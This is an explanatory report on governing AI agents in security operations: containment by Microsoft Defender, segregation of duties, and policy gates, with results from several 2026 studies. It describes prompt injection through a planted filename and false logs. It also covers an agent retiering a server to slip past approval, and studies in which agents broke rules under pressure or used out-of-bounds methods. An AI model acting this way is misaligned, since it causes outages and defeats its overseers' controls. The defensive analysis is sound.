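Defender took these steps through automatic attack disruption, a deployed system that varies its response by role. Microsoft lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models among its components, but it isn't a language-model agent of the kind proposed for the manufacturer. Defender is designed to combine signals from endpoints, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident rather than act on a single alert. It then identifies the assets that the attacker controls and acts if its confidence is high enough. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

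Isolation is enforced by software on the device itself, while containment is enforced by other protected machines nearby, so containment takes effect even if the suspect device is switched off. According to trackr.live, containment has little effect on a stolen laptop in a café with no protected machines around it. Isolation still cuts that laptop off. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time, because a long list can slow the machines that enforce it.

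How Defender contains an asset depends on the asset's role. Automatic isolation, in preview since Microsoft announced it in May 2026, applies only to workstations that run Defender. For domain controllers, DNS servers and DHCP servers, Defender uses selective blocking, which Sharon (2025) presented in *Automatic attack disruption* as a way to keep essential functions running. If the suspect machine is unmanaged or missing from the inventory, Defender blocks its address.

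Defender can also contain a user, which is milder than disabling the account. Protected machines then refuse that user's network sign-ins, file-sharing connections and remote desktop sessions, but the account stays enabled in the directory. Containment ends automatically within five days. However, enforcing it on a domain controller changes a group policy that then synchronises to the other controllers, so containing one account can alter settings on every domain controller in the company.

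Criticality also affects how much evidence Defender requires. *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (Fenigshtein, 2025) argues that critical servers have less routine activity, so an alert on one is more likely to be real and even a weak signal deserves attention. The same administrative command may be ordinary on a general-purpose server and suspicious on a domain controller. But acting on weaker signals where mistakes do the most harm is sensible only if the action is mild, so the argument supports partial containment much more strongly than isolation.

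Analysts can release a contained device or enable a disabled account by selecting it in the incident view or the Action center, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Undoing a user containment is harder to arrange at night, because it requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises customers to reserve for emergencies. If nobody on shift holds that role, a payroll manager may stay contained until morning. Microsoft also warns that a script that keeps all active employees' accounts enabled could mistakenly reactivate one that Defender has just disabled.

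### Exclusions, and the attacker's refuge

According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a customer's Security Administrator, or someone with a higher role, can exclude specific accounts, addresses or address ranges from automatic attack disruption. To exclude a group of devices, the administrator sets its automation level to "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for those devices. The procedure does not require the asset's owner, such as a payroll manager or plant engineer, to agree.

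Microsoft recommends against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. It says customers should use device group exclusions only for a limited number of devices. It still prefers exclusions to opting out of the feature, which customers must request through a support case. Customers who opt out still receive the alerts, but Defender takes no automatic action.

If a company excludes its payroll server from Defender's actions, an attacker can keep working from that server even after Defender removes them from every laptop. The machines companies most want to exclude are often attackers' main targets. Excluding an address range is riskier still, because the exclusion also covers any machine the attacker connects within that range.

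Microsoft's cases offer some indirect support for the argument that excluded machines give attackers a refuge. In the ransomware attack on the manufacturer, Microsoft suspects that the attackers obtained the administrator's credentials from machines without Defender. Fenigshtein describes an attack on a global company that used several vendors' EDR products. The attackers encrypted domain controllers protected by another vendor's product but not those running Defender. Microsoft selected both cases, and neither involved an excluded machine that was still sending alerts to a SOC. The argument is plausible without these cases, but they don't show how often exclusions help attackers.

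It is reasonable to exclude one emergency administrator's account entirely, provided that every sign-in to it raises an alarm. For most other assets, it is better to exclude particular actions. A Microsoft preview feature does this for Tier 0 systems. When a team installs Defender on such a machine, the team chooses which remote response actions the machine will accept, and nobody can change that choice after deployment. This is close to the "never" in the manufacturer's table. The restriction holds even if an attacker takes over an administrator's account, but responders can't lift it during an attack either.

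Microsoft's human-run response service is more accommodating about exclusions. Microsoft tells customers to put sensitive devices and users on an exclusion list, and its experts then advise on incidents involving them but take no action themselves. This is safer than a simple exclusion because somebody still handles the incident. A company that excludes assets from automation needs an equivalent, such as an on-call analyst who receives every alert from those assets.

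### Ranking the options with a score

A decision table gives the same answer for every laptop, however the attack is unfolding. A research system called AgentSOC compares the options afresh in each incident. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, use a language model to suggest explanations for the alerts and a graph of the network to discard those that seem impossible. A formula then ranks the responses:

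score = (0.7 × containment value) − (0.3 × business impact)

Companies can change the two weights to suit their tolerance for risk. Plans with a high projected impact go to an analyst, and lower-risk plans can run automatically.

In the demonstration, a finance employee's account on one workstation tries to access a database server it has never used before. The server has a criticality of nine out of ten. AgentSOC recommends isolating the workstation, which scores 0.599, with a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15. Disabling the account scores 0.498, and continued monitoring scores 0.105.

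That answer is sensible, but the question was fairly easy because isolating the database server was not among the options. The formula could also rank actions badly for a machine like that. An action with the maximum containment value and the maximum business impact, both 1, would score 0.4, well above monitoring. With these weights, the most disruptive action scores higher than monitoring whenever its containment value exceeds about 0.58. The main protection for critical machines is therefore the separate rule that sends high-impact plans to an analyst. A company that used such a score would still need the "never" entries in its table.

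Roy and Singh tested the design on a sample of 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, combined with an invented network of 50 machines. The system only dry-ran its responses, and the impact figures were simple estimates. The test showed that the parts can work together, but not how often the ranking would be right in a real company.

In the demonstration, AgentSOC rejected a harmless explanation, a misconfiguration, because the network graph contained no service or scheduled task linked to the user. This is worrying, since a task may be missing from a real inventory only because nobody recorded it.

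### Wrong labels and missing machines

trackr.live warns that a missing critical-asset tag can cause either of two errors in Defender. The system may consider a critical machine for full isolation, or it may fail to apply partial containment where it should. Because automatic isolation covers only workstations, the first error particularly threatens workstations that do unusual jobs. The manufacturer's plant control workstation might look much like an office computer to a classifier.

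Labels that are too high also cause trouble. If a laptop stays in Tier 0 after its owner leaves the IT department, the gate blocks isolation even if an analyst approves, and an attacker has more time while someone isolates the laptop another way.

Treating every unlabeled machine as Tier 0 stops the agent from isolating a vital one by accident, but it leaves more work for analysts. If 200 of the manufacturer's machines are missing from the inventory and the agent proposes isolating ten of them each night, the gate refuses all ten requests, and an analyst has to deal with ten machines that they can't look up either. The rule also makes the machines the company knows least about the hardest to contain, which helps an attacker who has compromised one.

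Finding out what a machine does can be slow. Microsoft notes that locating a device and its owner may take time, and that isolating an internet-connected device may require physical access if the network can't control which devices connect. Until the machine is identified, the gate needs a temporary rule based on something observable, such as which part of the network the machine is in. If an unknown machine is on the office network, the agent could have neighbouring machines block it for an hour while someone looks for the owner. If it is on the plant network, the agent should ask an engineer first. Whoever identifies the machine should label it before closing the incident, so that it isn't unknown in the next one.

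### Machines that control a physical process

The plant control workstation has its own column in the table because it is operational technology, meaning hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's separate guide to securing such systems, SP 800-82 Revision 3, covers their particular performance, reliability and safety requirements. Mistakenly isolating an office laptop interrupts someone's work for a few hours, but mistakenly isolating the plant workstation could leave operators unable to see or adjust a furnace that is still heating. That could cause an injury, which reconnecting the workstation would not undo.

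An agent can affect plant machines even if they run no security software. Industrial networks contain many devices that Defender doesn't manage, according to trackr.live. Automatic isolation has no effect on these devices, but neighbouring devices can still contain them. The agent can also stop the plant by isolating the domain controller that the plant software relies on, without acting on any machine in the plant.

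Cutting the whole plant network off from the office network to keep an attacker out could lock operators out while the machinery continues to run, because their sign-in checks cross the same boundary. Engineers would first have to provide a local way to sign in, test the separation during a planned stop and decide which machines must be shut down if it fails.

Roy and Singh leave networks that combine office and industrial systems to future work, so AgentSOC offers no tested method for this case. Until the engineers have approved and tested a specific response, the agent should send the shift engineer an alert with the evidence and leave the plant's connections unchanged.

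## Segregation of duties: who proposes, authorises, executes and reviews

The manufacturer's decision table sends some of the agent's requests to a person and refuses others. These controls offer little protection if the agent can approve its own requests or edit the table. Segregation of duties prevents this by having different parties make requests, approve them and edit the table.

### Where the principle comes from

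Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the idea separation of privilege. They credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). The 1975 definition already covers software that holds a key. It also covers mistakes and trickery, which are likelier failures for a SOC agent than betrayal.

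Businesses used the same idea against fraud. An employee who can both create and approve purchase orders can invent an order and pocket the money. If different people must create and approve orders, they have to collude, which is riskier for both. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) uses this example and traces how computer scientists adopted the principle. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made separation of duty one of their two main defences against fraud and error in commercial systems. They divided each process into steps and gave each step to a different person. Whoever certified a procedure as correct could not run it. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

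Simon and Zurko distinguish static from dynamic separation. Under static separation, a person who may approve orders may never create them. They consider this too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to do both jobs. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but restricts how that person uses them. The simplest version forbids using both at once. A more flexible version, which Simon and Zurko call history-based, lets a person perform any step but never all the steps on the same target.

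On the manufacturer's night shift, a static rule would make one analyst the permanent proposer and the other the permanent approver, so containment could stop if either was off sick. A history-based rule lets either analyst approve anything except their own proposals, but to enforce it, the gate must record who did what to which machine. The agent never needs to approve anything, so the static rule suits it better and is much easier to check.

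Control AC-5 in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access permissions that support the separation. The organisation decides which duties those are.

### Least privilege and redundancy are different things

A company needs both least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs, and segregation of duties, which limits what each can do alone. An agent whose job is to isolate laptops satisfies least privilege if it has permission to do only that, but it can still isolate the wrong laptop without anyone else's agreement. Conversely, two administrators may have far more access than they need and still be unable to wipe a server without each other.

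Segregation of duties requires both parties to act, whereas with redundancy either one is enough, as with the manufacturer's two domain controllers.

If the manufacturer installs a second agent, requiring both to agree before a machine is isolated makes wrong isolations rarer but missed attacks more common. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent wrongly proposes isolation in 4% of cases where a machine is healthy and overlooks 5% of real infections, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either agent can isolate a machine, healthy machines go offline in 7.84% of such cases and infected machines are missed 0.25% of the time. If both must agree, those rates are 0.16% and 9.75%.

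### The duties in a containment action

Containment involves at least seven duties. The manufacturer could assign them like this:

| Duty | The payroll server at 02:10 | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Raise the alert and link the suspicious sign-in | EDR and SIEM |
| Propose | Recommend isolating the server | AI agent |
| Authorise | Decide whether the isolation may run | Policy gate for routine actions, an analyst for the rest |
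| Execute | Send the command | A small program that holds the Defender credential |
| Verify | Check that the right machine is offline, that it was compromised and that other services still work | Monitoring tools and an analyst |
| Restore | Release the server | Analyst |
| Edit rules or asset records | Change a tier, budget or exclusion | Policy engineer and service managers |

The last column can list different names even when the duties aren't separate. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes a static policy in terms of how many users must cooperate before they have all the permissions needed for a sensitive task. This suggests a test in which the manufacturer lists every combination of permissions that is enough to take the payroll server offline, then checks whether any one party holds a complete combination. These combinations include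 permission to propose and authorise, the Defender credential alone, and permission to propose and edit asset tiers. The last is easy to miss because neither permission looks like permission to approve anything.

If the agent both proposes and authorises an action, nothing stops a misread log from causing an outage. Letting the agent both propose and execute can be just as bad. An agent that holds the Defender credential can send commands directly, so the approval gate works only if the agent consults it. The credential should instead belong to the small program that executes commands and accepts orders only from the gate. That program must also check that each order is exactly the one the gate approved. Otherwise the agent could get approval to act on a laptop and then substitute the payroll server.

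Execution and verification need to be separate. Defender may accept an order to isolate a laptop that is switched off, and a program that checks its own work could then record the laptop as isolated while the order is still pending. A network monitor that looks for the laptop's traffic would be a more reliable check.

The proposer shouldn't verify its own diagnosis. If the agent supplies the confirmation that lets a staged response continue, it sets its own blast-radius limit. Whoever edits the rules should not be able to alter the record of those edits, because reviewers need that record to find improper changes.

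Some duties can safely stay together. The same software can detect and propose, since neither step changes anything on the network. An analyst who approved an isolation should also be able to end it, because waiting for another signature prolongs the outage. But the agent should only be able to propose ending an isolation, because an attacker would try to trick it into reconnecting a compromised machine.

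### The confused deputy

A program with broad permissions can harm its owner without malfunctioning or being taken over. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the company's own directory so that it could record statistics in a file there.

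The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions for the customer's work and Tymshare's for the statistics, but could not specify which set the operating system should apply. Rejecting the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and rejecting the whole directory would have blocked legitimate uses. Hardy also stresses that the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous later, when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

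The same thing can happen to a SOC agent. Suppose the manufacturer first uses its agent only to summarise alerts, so text planted in a log can at worst produce a misleading summary. Then an administrator lets the agent isolate machines, without changing the summarising code. An attacker on the laptop, who has no right to isolate anything, creates a file and writes in its name that the payroll server is the source of the infection and needs immediate isolation. The agent reads the name and uses its own permission to isolate the server.

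Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file but could not give it one for the bills. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a vendor of code-scanning tools, predicts that AI agents will create more confused deputies and recommends the same remedy. In the SOC, when the EDR raises an alert on a laptop, the gate could give the agent a ticket to isolate that laptop. Planted text might persuade the agent that the payroll server is infected, but the agent would have no ticket to isolate it.

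This works only if the attacker can't influence which tickets the gate issues. An attacker who runs well-known malware on the payroll server will trigger a genuine alert there, and the gate will issue a ticket. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines freedom from such attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations. A SOC can't simply keep untrusted data away from the agent, because the agent's job is to read it.

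Taking execution away from the agent helps, but it can make the gate a confused deputy, because the gate now has the authority while the agent names the target. If the gate approves any well-formed request, an attacker who fools the agent also gets the gate's approval. The gate therefore needs access to the original alert as well as the asset inventory.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

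The case for separation rests on four premises:

1. Any single party will sometimes be mistaken, deceived or compromised.
2. A harmful action can't happen unless another party agrees to it.
3. The other party usually notices when the first is wrong.
4. The harm avoided is worth the delay and the good actions wrongly refused.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, for language models or for people. The second depends on engineering, and the test with combinations of permissions can check it. The fourth depends on how fast attacks spread. Many two-agent designs are weakest on the third, which requires the parties to fail in different cases. It is easy to assume that they do, but this is hard to establish.

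The chance that a wrong action gets through is:

P(wrong action runs) = P(proposer errs) × P(checker misses the error, given that the proposer erred)

In a hypothetical example, the proposer errs in 4% of cases. If the checker misses 10% of those errors, 0.4% of all cases end in a wrong action. But if an attacker has altered a log that both parties read, the false record that misled the proposer will probably mislead the checker too. If the checker then misses 80% of the errors, 3.2% of cases end in a wrong action, so the company pays for two parties but gets only slightly more protection than one would provide.

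In practice, the proposer's errors have mixed causes. If a quarter come from altered logs and the rest from ordinary misjudgement, the checker misses 27.5% of them overall and 1.1% of cases go wrong. Nearly three-quarters of those failures involve altered logs. An attacker can deliberately increase that share, so a miss rate measured on ordinary nights may be a poor guide to the miss rate on a night when one is trying to provoke an outage.

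For attacks of this kind, a company gains more from giving the checker different evidence than from buying a better model for the proposer. In the worst case, a model that halves the proposer's error rate cuts wrong actions from 3.2% to 1.6%. Giving the checker a record that the attacker couldn't alter, such as traffic logs from a network device, might bring the figure back to 0.4%.

The older literature focused mainly on conspiracy. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for each operation, so that a would-be fraudster could not count on being paired with an accomplice. AI agents can fail together without conspiring. If a checker is chosen at random from ten copies of the same model, all reading the same log, the check is equally weak whichever copy is chosen.

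### Arrangements that may only look separate

Two agents built on the same model only partly separate duties. If each has its own credential and runs in its own process, an attacker who steals one credential can't complete the task. But the agents are likely to misread the same evidence in the same way, and planted text that works on one will probably work on the other. Using models from two companies should help with mistakes that come from training, but not with a false log entry that any competent reader would believe. The manufacturer could reasonably use two copies of one model to check routine laptop isolations. For the payroll server, it needs a person or program that checks the action against different evidence.

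A critic agent that sees only the proposer's summary is weaker still. Suppose the proposer mistakes a routine sign-in check for a logon to the domain controller and writes that the stolen account "logged on to the controller". The critic can question whether that statement justifies isolation, and it may suggest a milder action, but it can't discover that the statement is false. The critic does avoid reading the attacker's raw text directly, but the proposer may copy that text into the summary, and the loss of omitted evidence usually outweighs this advantage. A better critic gets the incident number, retrieves the records itself and reaches a conclusion before it sees the proposer's.

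If all the agents share one service account, separation between them can't be enforced. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and therefore as its unit of accountability. Agents that sign in with the same account are one principal, so the approval gate can't check whether the agent approving an isolation is the one that proposed it, and an investigator can't determine this from the log afterwards. Giving one program two accounts doesn't separate duties either, because the log shows two names but a single hijacked program controls both. Simon and Zurko make this point about people when they say that duties must be divided between users and not merely between the accounts those users hold.

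An agent that can edit asset tiers breaks segregation of duties, even if it can't approve anything. Suppose that at 02:10 the payroll server is in Tier 1, so isolating it requires an analyst's approval. The agent moves the server to Tier 2, then requests isolation. The gate lets the action run unless it uses the tier from before the incident. The agent had permission for both steps, but nobody agreed to take payroll offline. Agents often discover wrong records, so it makes sense to involve them in record-keeping, but they should submit corrections to the service's manager instead of making the changes themselves.

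The hardest duties to separate are writing the policy and approving exceptions to it, because the engineer who wrote the rules probably understands them best. But an exception changes the rules for one occasion, so an engineer who can grant one alone can get past any restriction in the table. Even an honest engineer who forgot that the factory time clocks depend on the payroll server when they wrote the rule will probably forget it again when they consider the exception. With two engineers, each can approve exceptions to rules that the other wrote. A company with only one could ask the payroll manager to approve exceptions that affect payroll. If neither arrangement is possible at night, the exception should expire by morning and someone else should review it.

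### A second administrator, and the attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, an attack that disrupted the network of Stryker, a large US medical technology company, showed what can happen when one account has too much power, though it involved human administrators' accounts rather than AI agents. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to order processing, manufacturing and shipping, and delayed shipments forced the rescheduling of some surgeries that used personalised implants. Its manufacturing network was fully running again in early April, according to NeuroNews International's *Stryker’s global manufacturing network now “fully operational” following cyberattack* (2026).

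How the attackers did it is less certain. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer, which relied on an unnamed source. According to that report, the attackers took over an administrator's account for Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices remotely. They used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account, and then ordered Intune to wipe almost 80,000 devices within hours. The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Cisco's threat researchers also thought the attackers had probably reached the Intune console.

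Stryker initially said it had found no malware. By 23 March its investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity, though it could not spread. That finding is consistent with the reported wipes, because Intune's wipe command would have erased the devices without a separate wiping program.

The official response is better documented. On 18 March, CISA (2026) named Stryker in an alert about attacks on endpoint management systems and warned of attackers who misuse legitimate management software. It urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account for sensitive actions such as wiping devices, and for changes to scripts and administrators' roles. It also recommended least privilege and phishing-resistant sign-in methods. CISA's COUN7ER database has a separate entry for the approval requirement, *Enable Multiple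 Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111*.

Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how multi admin approval works in Intune. An administrator requests a wipe and gives a reason. Someone in a designated group of approvers accepts or rejects the request. If they accept, the first administrator must return and press "Complete". Nobody can approve their own request, and even a Global Administrator needs another administrator's approval. A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days.

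This rule would probably have stopped the sequence that BleepingComputer's source described if it had covered wipes and role changes and Stryker's attackers had had only one account. It would have been less reliable once they had a Global Administrator account. Intune checks that two accounts took part but can't establish that they belong to different people, so an attacker who can create another account and add it to the approvers' group may be able to supply both approvals. The company therefore has to protect membership of that group at least as carefully as the wipe command. A cap on wipes per hour would still apply if the attacker controlled both accounts.

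The approval rule can also lock out the people who set it up. If a company requires approval for all role changes before it has given the approvers their roles, nobody can approve the change that assigns those roles. Microsoft's fix starts with deleting the policy on role changes. A company should test whether one administrator can do that alone, because an attacker could use the same step to bypass approval. Approval can also be slow because Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests. Microsoft advises administrators to contact approvers directly when a request is urgent, which at night means phoning them.

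Until June 2026, the second-approval rule applied to signed-in administrators but not to software using its own credentials, according to Patch My PC, which sells tools for updating software through Intune. A script or an agent with the right permission could wipe devices without a second approval, even in a company that required one for every human administrator. Microsoft closed this gap in an update that month.

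Microsoft says software must now follow a similar procedure. The program submits a request with a justification, Intune blocks the action and returns a code, a human administrator approves the request, and the program resubmits it with the code. A program can never approve a request, even one from another program. This is the kind of static separation that suits an AI agent. The only device actions it covers are wiping, retiring and deleting, so it doesn't govern isolation in Defender. The manufacturer still needs its own approval gate for isolation.

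Companies whose scripts can't yet handle the new procedure may exclude a particular program from it. A second administrator must approve the exclusion, after which the program's requests don't need approval under that policy. If the manufacturer excluded its SOC agent from the policy on device actions, and the agent had permission to wipe devices, one human decision would authorise every later wipe.

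## Policy checks outside the model, and what tests of them found

A policy gate runs outside the model, so it doesn't rely on the model to enforce its rules. The easiest way to limit the manufacturer's agent would be to write the decision table into its instructions, telling it to ask before isolating a server and never to isolate a domain controller. The agent would often obey, but only the model would be enforcing the rules meant to restrain it.

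### Why an instruction is not a limit

A model receives its instructions (the prompt) in the same stream of text as the logs it examines. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, argues that untrusted data can therefore override a rule in the prompt, however carefully worded.

Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organisations on tasks they could finish only by breaking a rule. One task was to make a payment that still lacked its second signature. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. The figure rose to 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to keep going until the job was done and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early.

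The agents rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule was in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it.

Agents broke the same rules far less often when the user stated them directly, in 8.5% of runs under the same pressure. Wording and placement therefore matter, but a company would not accept that failure rate for its domain controllers. Results also varied widely by model. With the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs under pressure and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Every scenario forced a conflict between the rule and the task, so these rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Agents also acted outside their assigned scope in evaluations during 2026. Lee and colleagues cite an incident in which agents trained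 to persist increasingly used out-of-bounds methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

A model that follows every instruction can still break a rule if it lacks the fact that determines whether the rule applies. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, gave five models ordinary office requests, such as sharing a folder with a new colleague. One file in that folder was restricted to the personnel department and management, but the model had no information showing this. In 60 such cases, each model carried out between 54 and 59 forbidden actions. Similarly, an instruction never to isolate a Tier 0 machine won't protect a domain controller if the agent sees only an address and no record that it belongs to a domain controller.

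*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a gate can stop actions that a prompt alone does not. It tested three models on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. Although the models had the company's full policy in their prompts throughout, a gate enforcing the same policy blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 combinations of task and model for the airline, and in 72 of 342 for the retailer. The gate returned a reason for each refusal, so the agent could try a permitted route. Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. Refunds and cancellations differ greatly from incident response, but these results show that a gate need not make an agent less useful.

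### An isolation request passes through the gate

At 02:12 the agent decides that the payroll server needs isolating. It sends the gate a typed request, a form with fixed fields for the action, the machine's permanent ID, the log records that support the request, the length of the isolation and the way to reverse it. The gate rejects the form if a field is missing or the action isn't on its list. The agent can add a written explanation for the analyst, but the gate ignores it, so a persuasive explanation can't change the decision. Jing (2026) writes in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* that such a gate decides about the action and not the intent behind it.

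Next the gate looks up the server in the company's inventory, which places it in Tier 1 and lists the factory time clocks as depending on it. The budget counter shows three isolations in the past hour. The gate also reads the change records, which list approved maintenance, the machines it covers, the actions it permits and who approved it.

Suppose one of these records lists a transfer of payroll data by IT staff between 01:00 and 04:00. The unusual sign-in may be part of that work, and isolation could interrupt the transfer. The sign-in could still be malicious, since an attacker may have chosen a maintenance night, so the sensible response is to show the record to an analyst.

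The gate must fetch all this itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it. Wu and Gong built a checker that looked up each document's permitted readers and each contact's status in a model of the organisation. It classified 93.0% of the cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that examined only the content. However, the organisation was invented and its records contained every fact the checker needed, whereas the manufacturer's inventory will be incomplete.

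The gate then applies its rules. The budget rule allows the isolation, because three is below the limit of ten, but the tier and maintenance rules both require a person's approval. The gate follows the strictest result, so the verdict is "ask". Palumbo and colleagues' system works similarly. One denial overrides any number of permissions, and a default applies if no rule covers the action. The manufacturer's default should be to ask. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, the check itself typically took less than a millisecond.

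The gate pages the analyst, who sees the request, the evidence and the maintenance record. If the analyst approves, the gate checks the records again in case they changed during the wait, then passes the order to the program that holds the Defender credential. Jing's gate ties each approval to one action, one target and one set of arguments, and the agent can use it only once.

Finally, the gate writes a log entry. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a SOC agent that needs a person to click to approve before it disconnects a host, lists useful contents for the entry: the system state, the policy version, the agent's confidence, the evidence it cited and the time. If the payroll isolation turns out to be a mistake, the company can use the entry to work out whether a rule was wrong or a record was out of date, but only if the gate saved the records as they stood at 02:12, since someone may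 have corrected them by morning.

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate, with no saved password or remote command line as a way round it, and the facts supplied to the gate are accurate. Even then, the gate enforces the policy as written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open research problem whether a written policy captures what its writers intended.

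### SOCpilot: 200 real incidents

Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested a check of this kind on 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each write two response plans per incident, one with the SOC's rules in the prompt and one without, which produced 800 plans. The models could only make proposals for an analyst to read.

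Each plan was a list of actions chosen from five possibilities: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrators' credentials, block an outside address or restore a host. A deterministic program, the verifier, checked the list against four rules. Two rules required approval, one for isolation and the other for restoration. The third required isolation when the telemetry showed one particular sign of remote control, and the fourth required evidence collection before restoration. No incident or plan triggered the last two rules, so the results cover only the approval rules.

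| Model | Rules in the prompt | Plans with a violation | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 89 | 9 |

The same text made Claude's plans much less compliant and GPT-5.2's slightly more compliant. Almost all of Claude's additional violations came from restoring hosts. Barbieri and colleagues don't identify a cause. A rule about restoring hosts may have prompted Claude to consider that option, but the experiment can't confirm this. In three reruns, the proportion of incidents with a violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%.

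The 87% figure overstates the problem because the models had no way to request approval. A plan broke a rule if it included an isolation or restoration for which the case file showed no approval, so the models could comply only by leaving the action out. An analyst who suggests isolating a host and waits for a decision has done nothing wrong. The figure matters more for an agent that can execute its own plan, because nobody would review the action before it caused an outage.

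The comparison with human analysts is weaker still. Their recorded responses to the same 200 incidents contained no violations, but this result follows largely from the study's assumptions. The researchers had no approval logs for the machines concerned. They translated the analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions and inferred approvals from the same translation. If an analyst had isolated a host, the isolation counted as approved. The translated records contained no restorations, so the analysts could not have broken the restoration rule.

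In the published counts, the models recommended isolation almost every time, whether or not the analysts had isolated a host. Analysts isolated a host in 191 incidents and not in the other nine, and the models produced four plans per incident. In the nine incidents without isolation, 35 of the 36 plans recommended it, which is also the number of isolations the verifier removed. In the other incidents, 721 of 764 plans (94%) recommended it. Nine incidents are too few to measure how well the models identify unnecessary isolation, but these gave no sign that they could.

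The verifier removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). No plan lost an action that the analysts had taken, but this too follows largely from the scoring, which counted actions in the analysts' records as approved, so the verifier left them alone.

If the agent is right that a host needs isolating, a verifier that deletes the proposal instead of sending it to a person for approval leaves the attacker connected, and the analyst may not know that isolation was suggested. Barbieri and colleagues recalculated the results with the 466 actions sent to a person instead of removed. For Claude's plans with the rules in the prompt, an analyst would have had to decide on 182 actions across 200 incidents. The share of proposed actions that matched the analysts' own would have been 66.7%, compared with 92.7% after removal, so the higher figure came partly from removing decisions that a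 person still had to make.

SOCpilot also can't show how well a gate protects critical machines, because the researchers filled the asset criticality field in the case files with the severity of the incident. A rule based on that field would treat a laptop in a severe incident as more critical than a domain controller in a minor one.

### Agent-Lock: rules that read the SOC's records

Agent-Lock is more like the gate in the manufacturer's example because it checks an agent that can execute actions. It was presented by Addington in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* at a workshop in February 2026. It keeps registries of asset tiers and owners, accounts and their roles, business hours and maintenance windows, change tickets, action budgets, and the connections that monitoring and sign-in depend on. It also keeps a trust score for each source of evidence.

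Agent-Lock works in three stages. Before the agent reads the logs, the first stage removes text that looks like an instruction and tags each field with its source. In the second, the gate checks the agent's typed request against the registries and the trust scores. The third examines sequences of actions, enforcing the budgets and a rule that monitoring and sign-in services must stay reachable. The gate can allow a request, block it or send it to a person. More than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds also go to a person, even if the gate would have allowed each one alone.

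Addington tested the design on 50 synthetic cases, running each one five times. Each case combined network traffic from a public dataset with invented SOC records. Twenty cases contained clear threats, 15 unusual but harmless activity, 10 prompt injections, and 5 false logs that implicated the company's own machines.

| Measure | Agent alone | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out (clear threats) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
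| Violations (harmless activity) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations (injections and false logs) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The middle column shows that requiring a well-formed request gives little protection, because a deceived agent can still produce one. The trust-score check gave more protection. Eight of the ten injections succeeded with it off, and none did with it on. With the check on, however, Agent-Lock also rejected 6% of valid responses to real threats.

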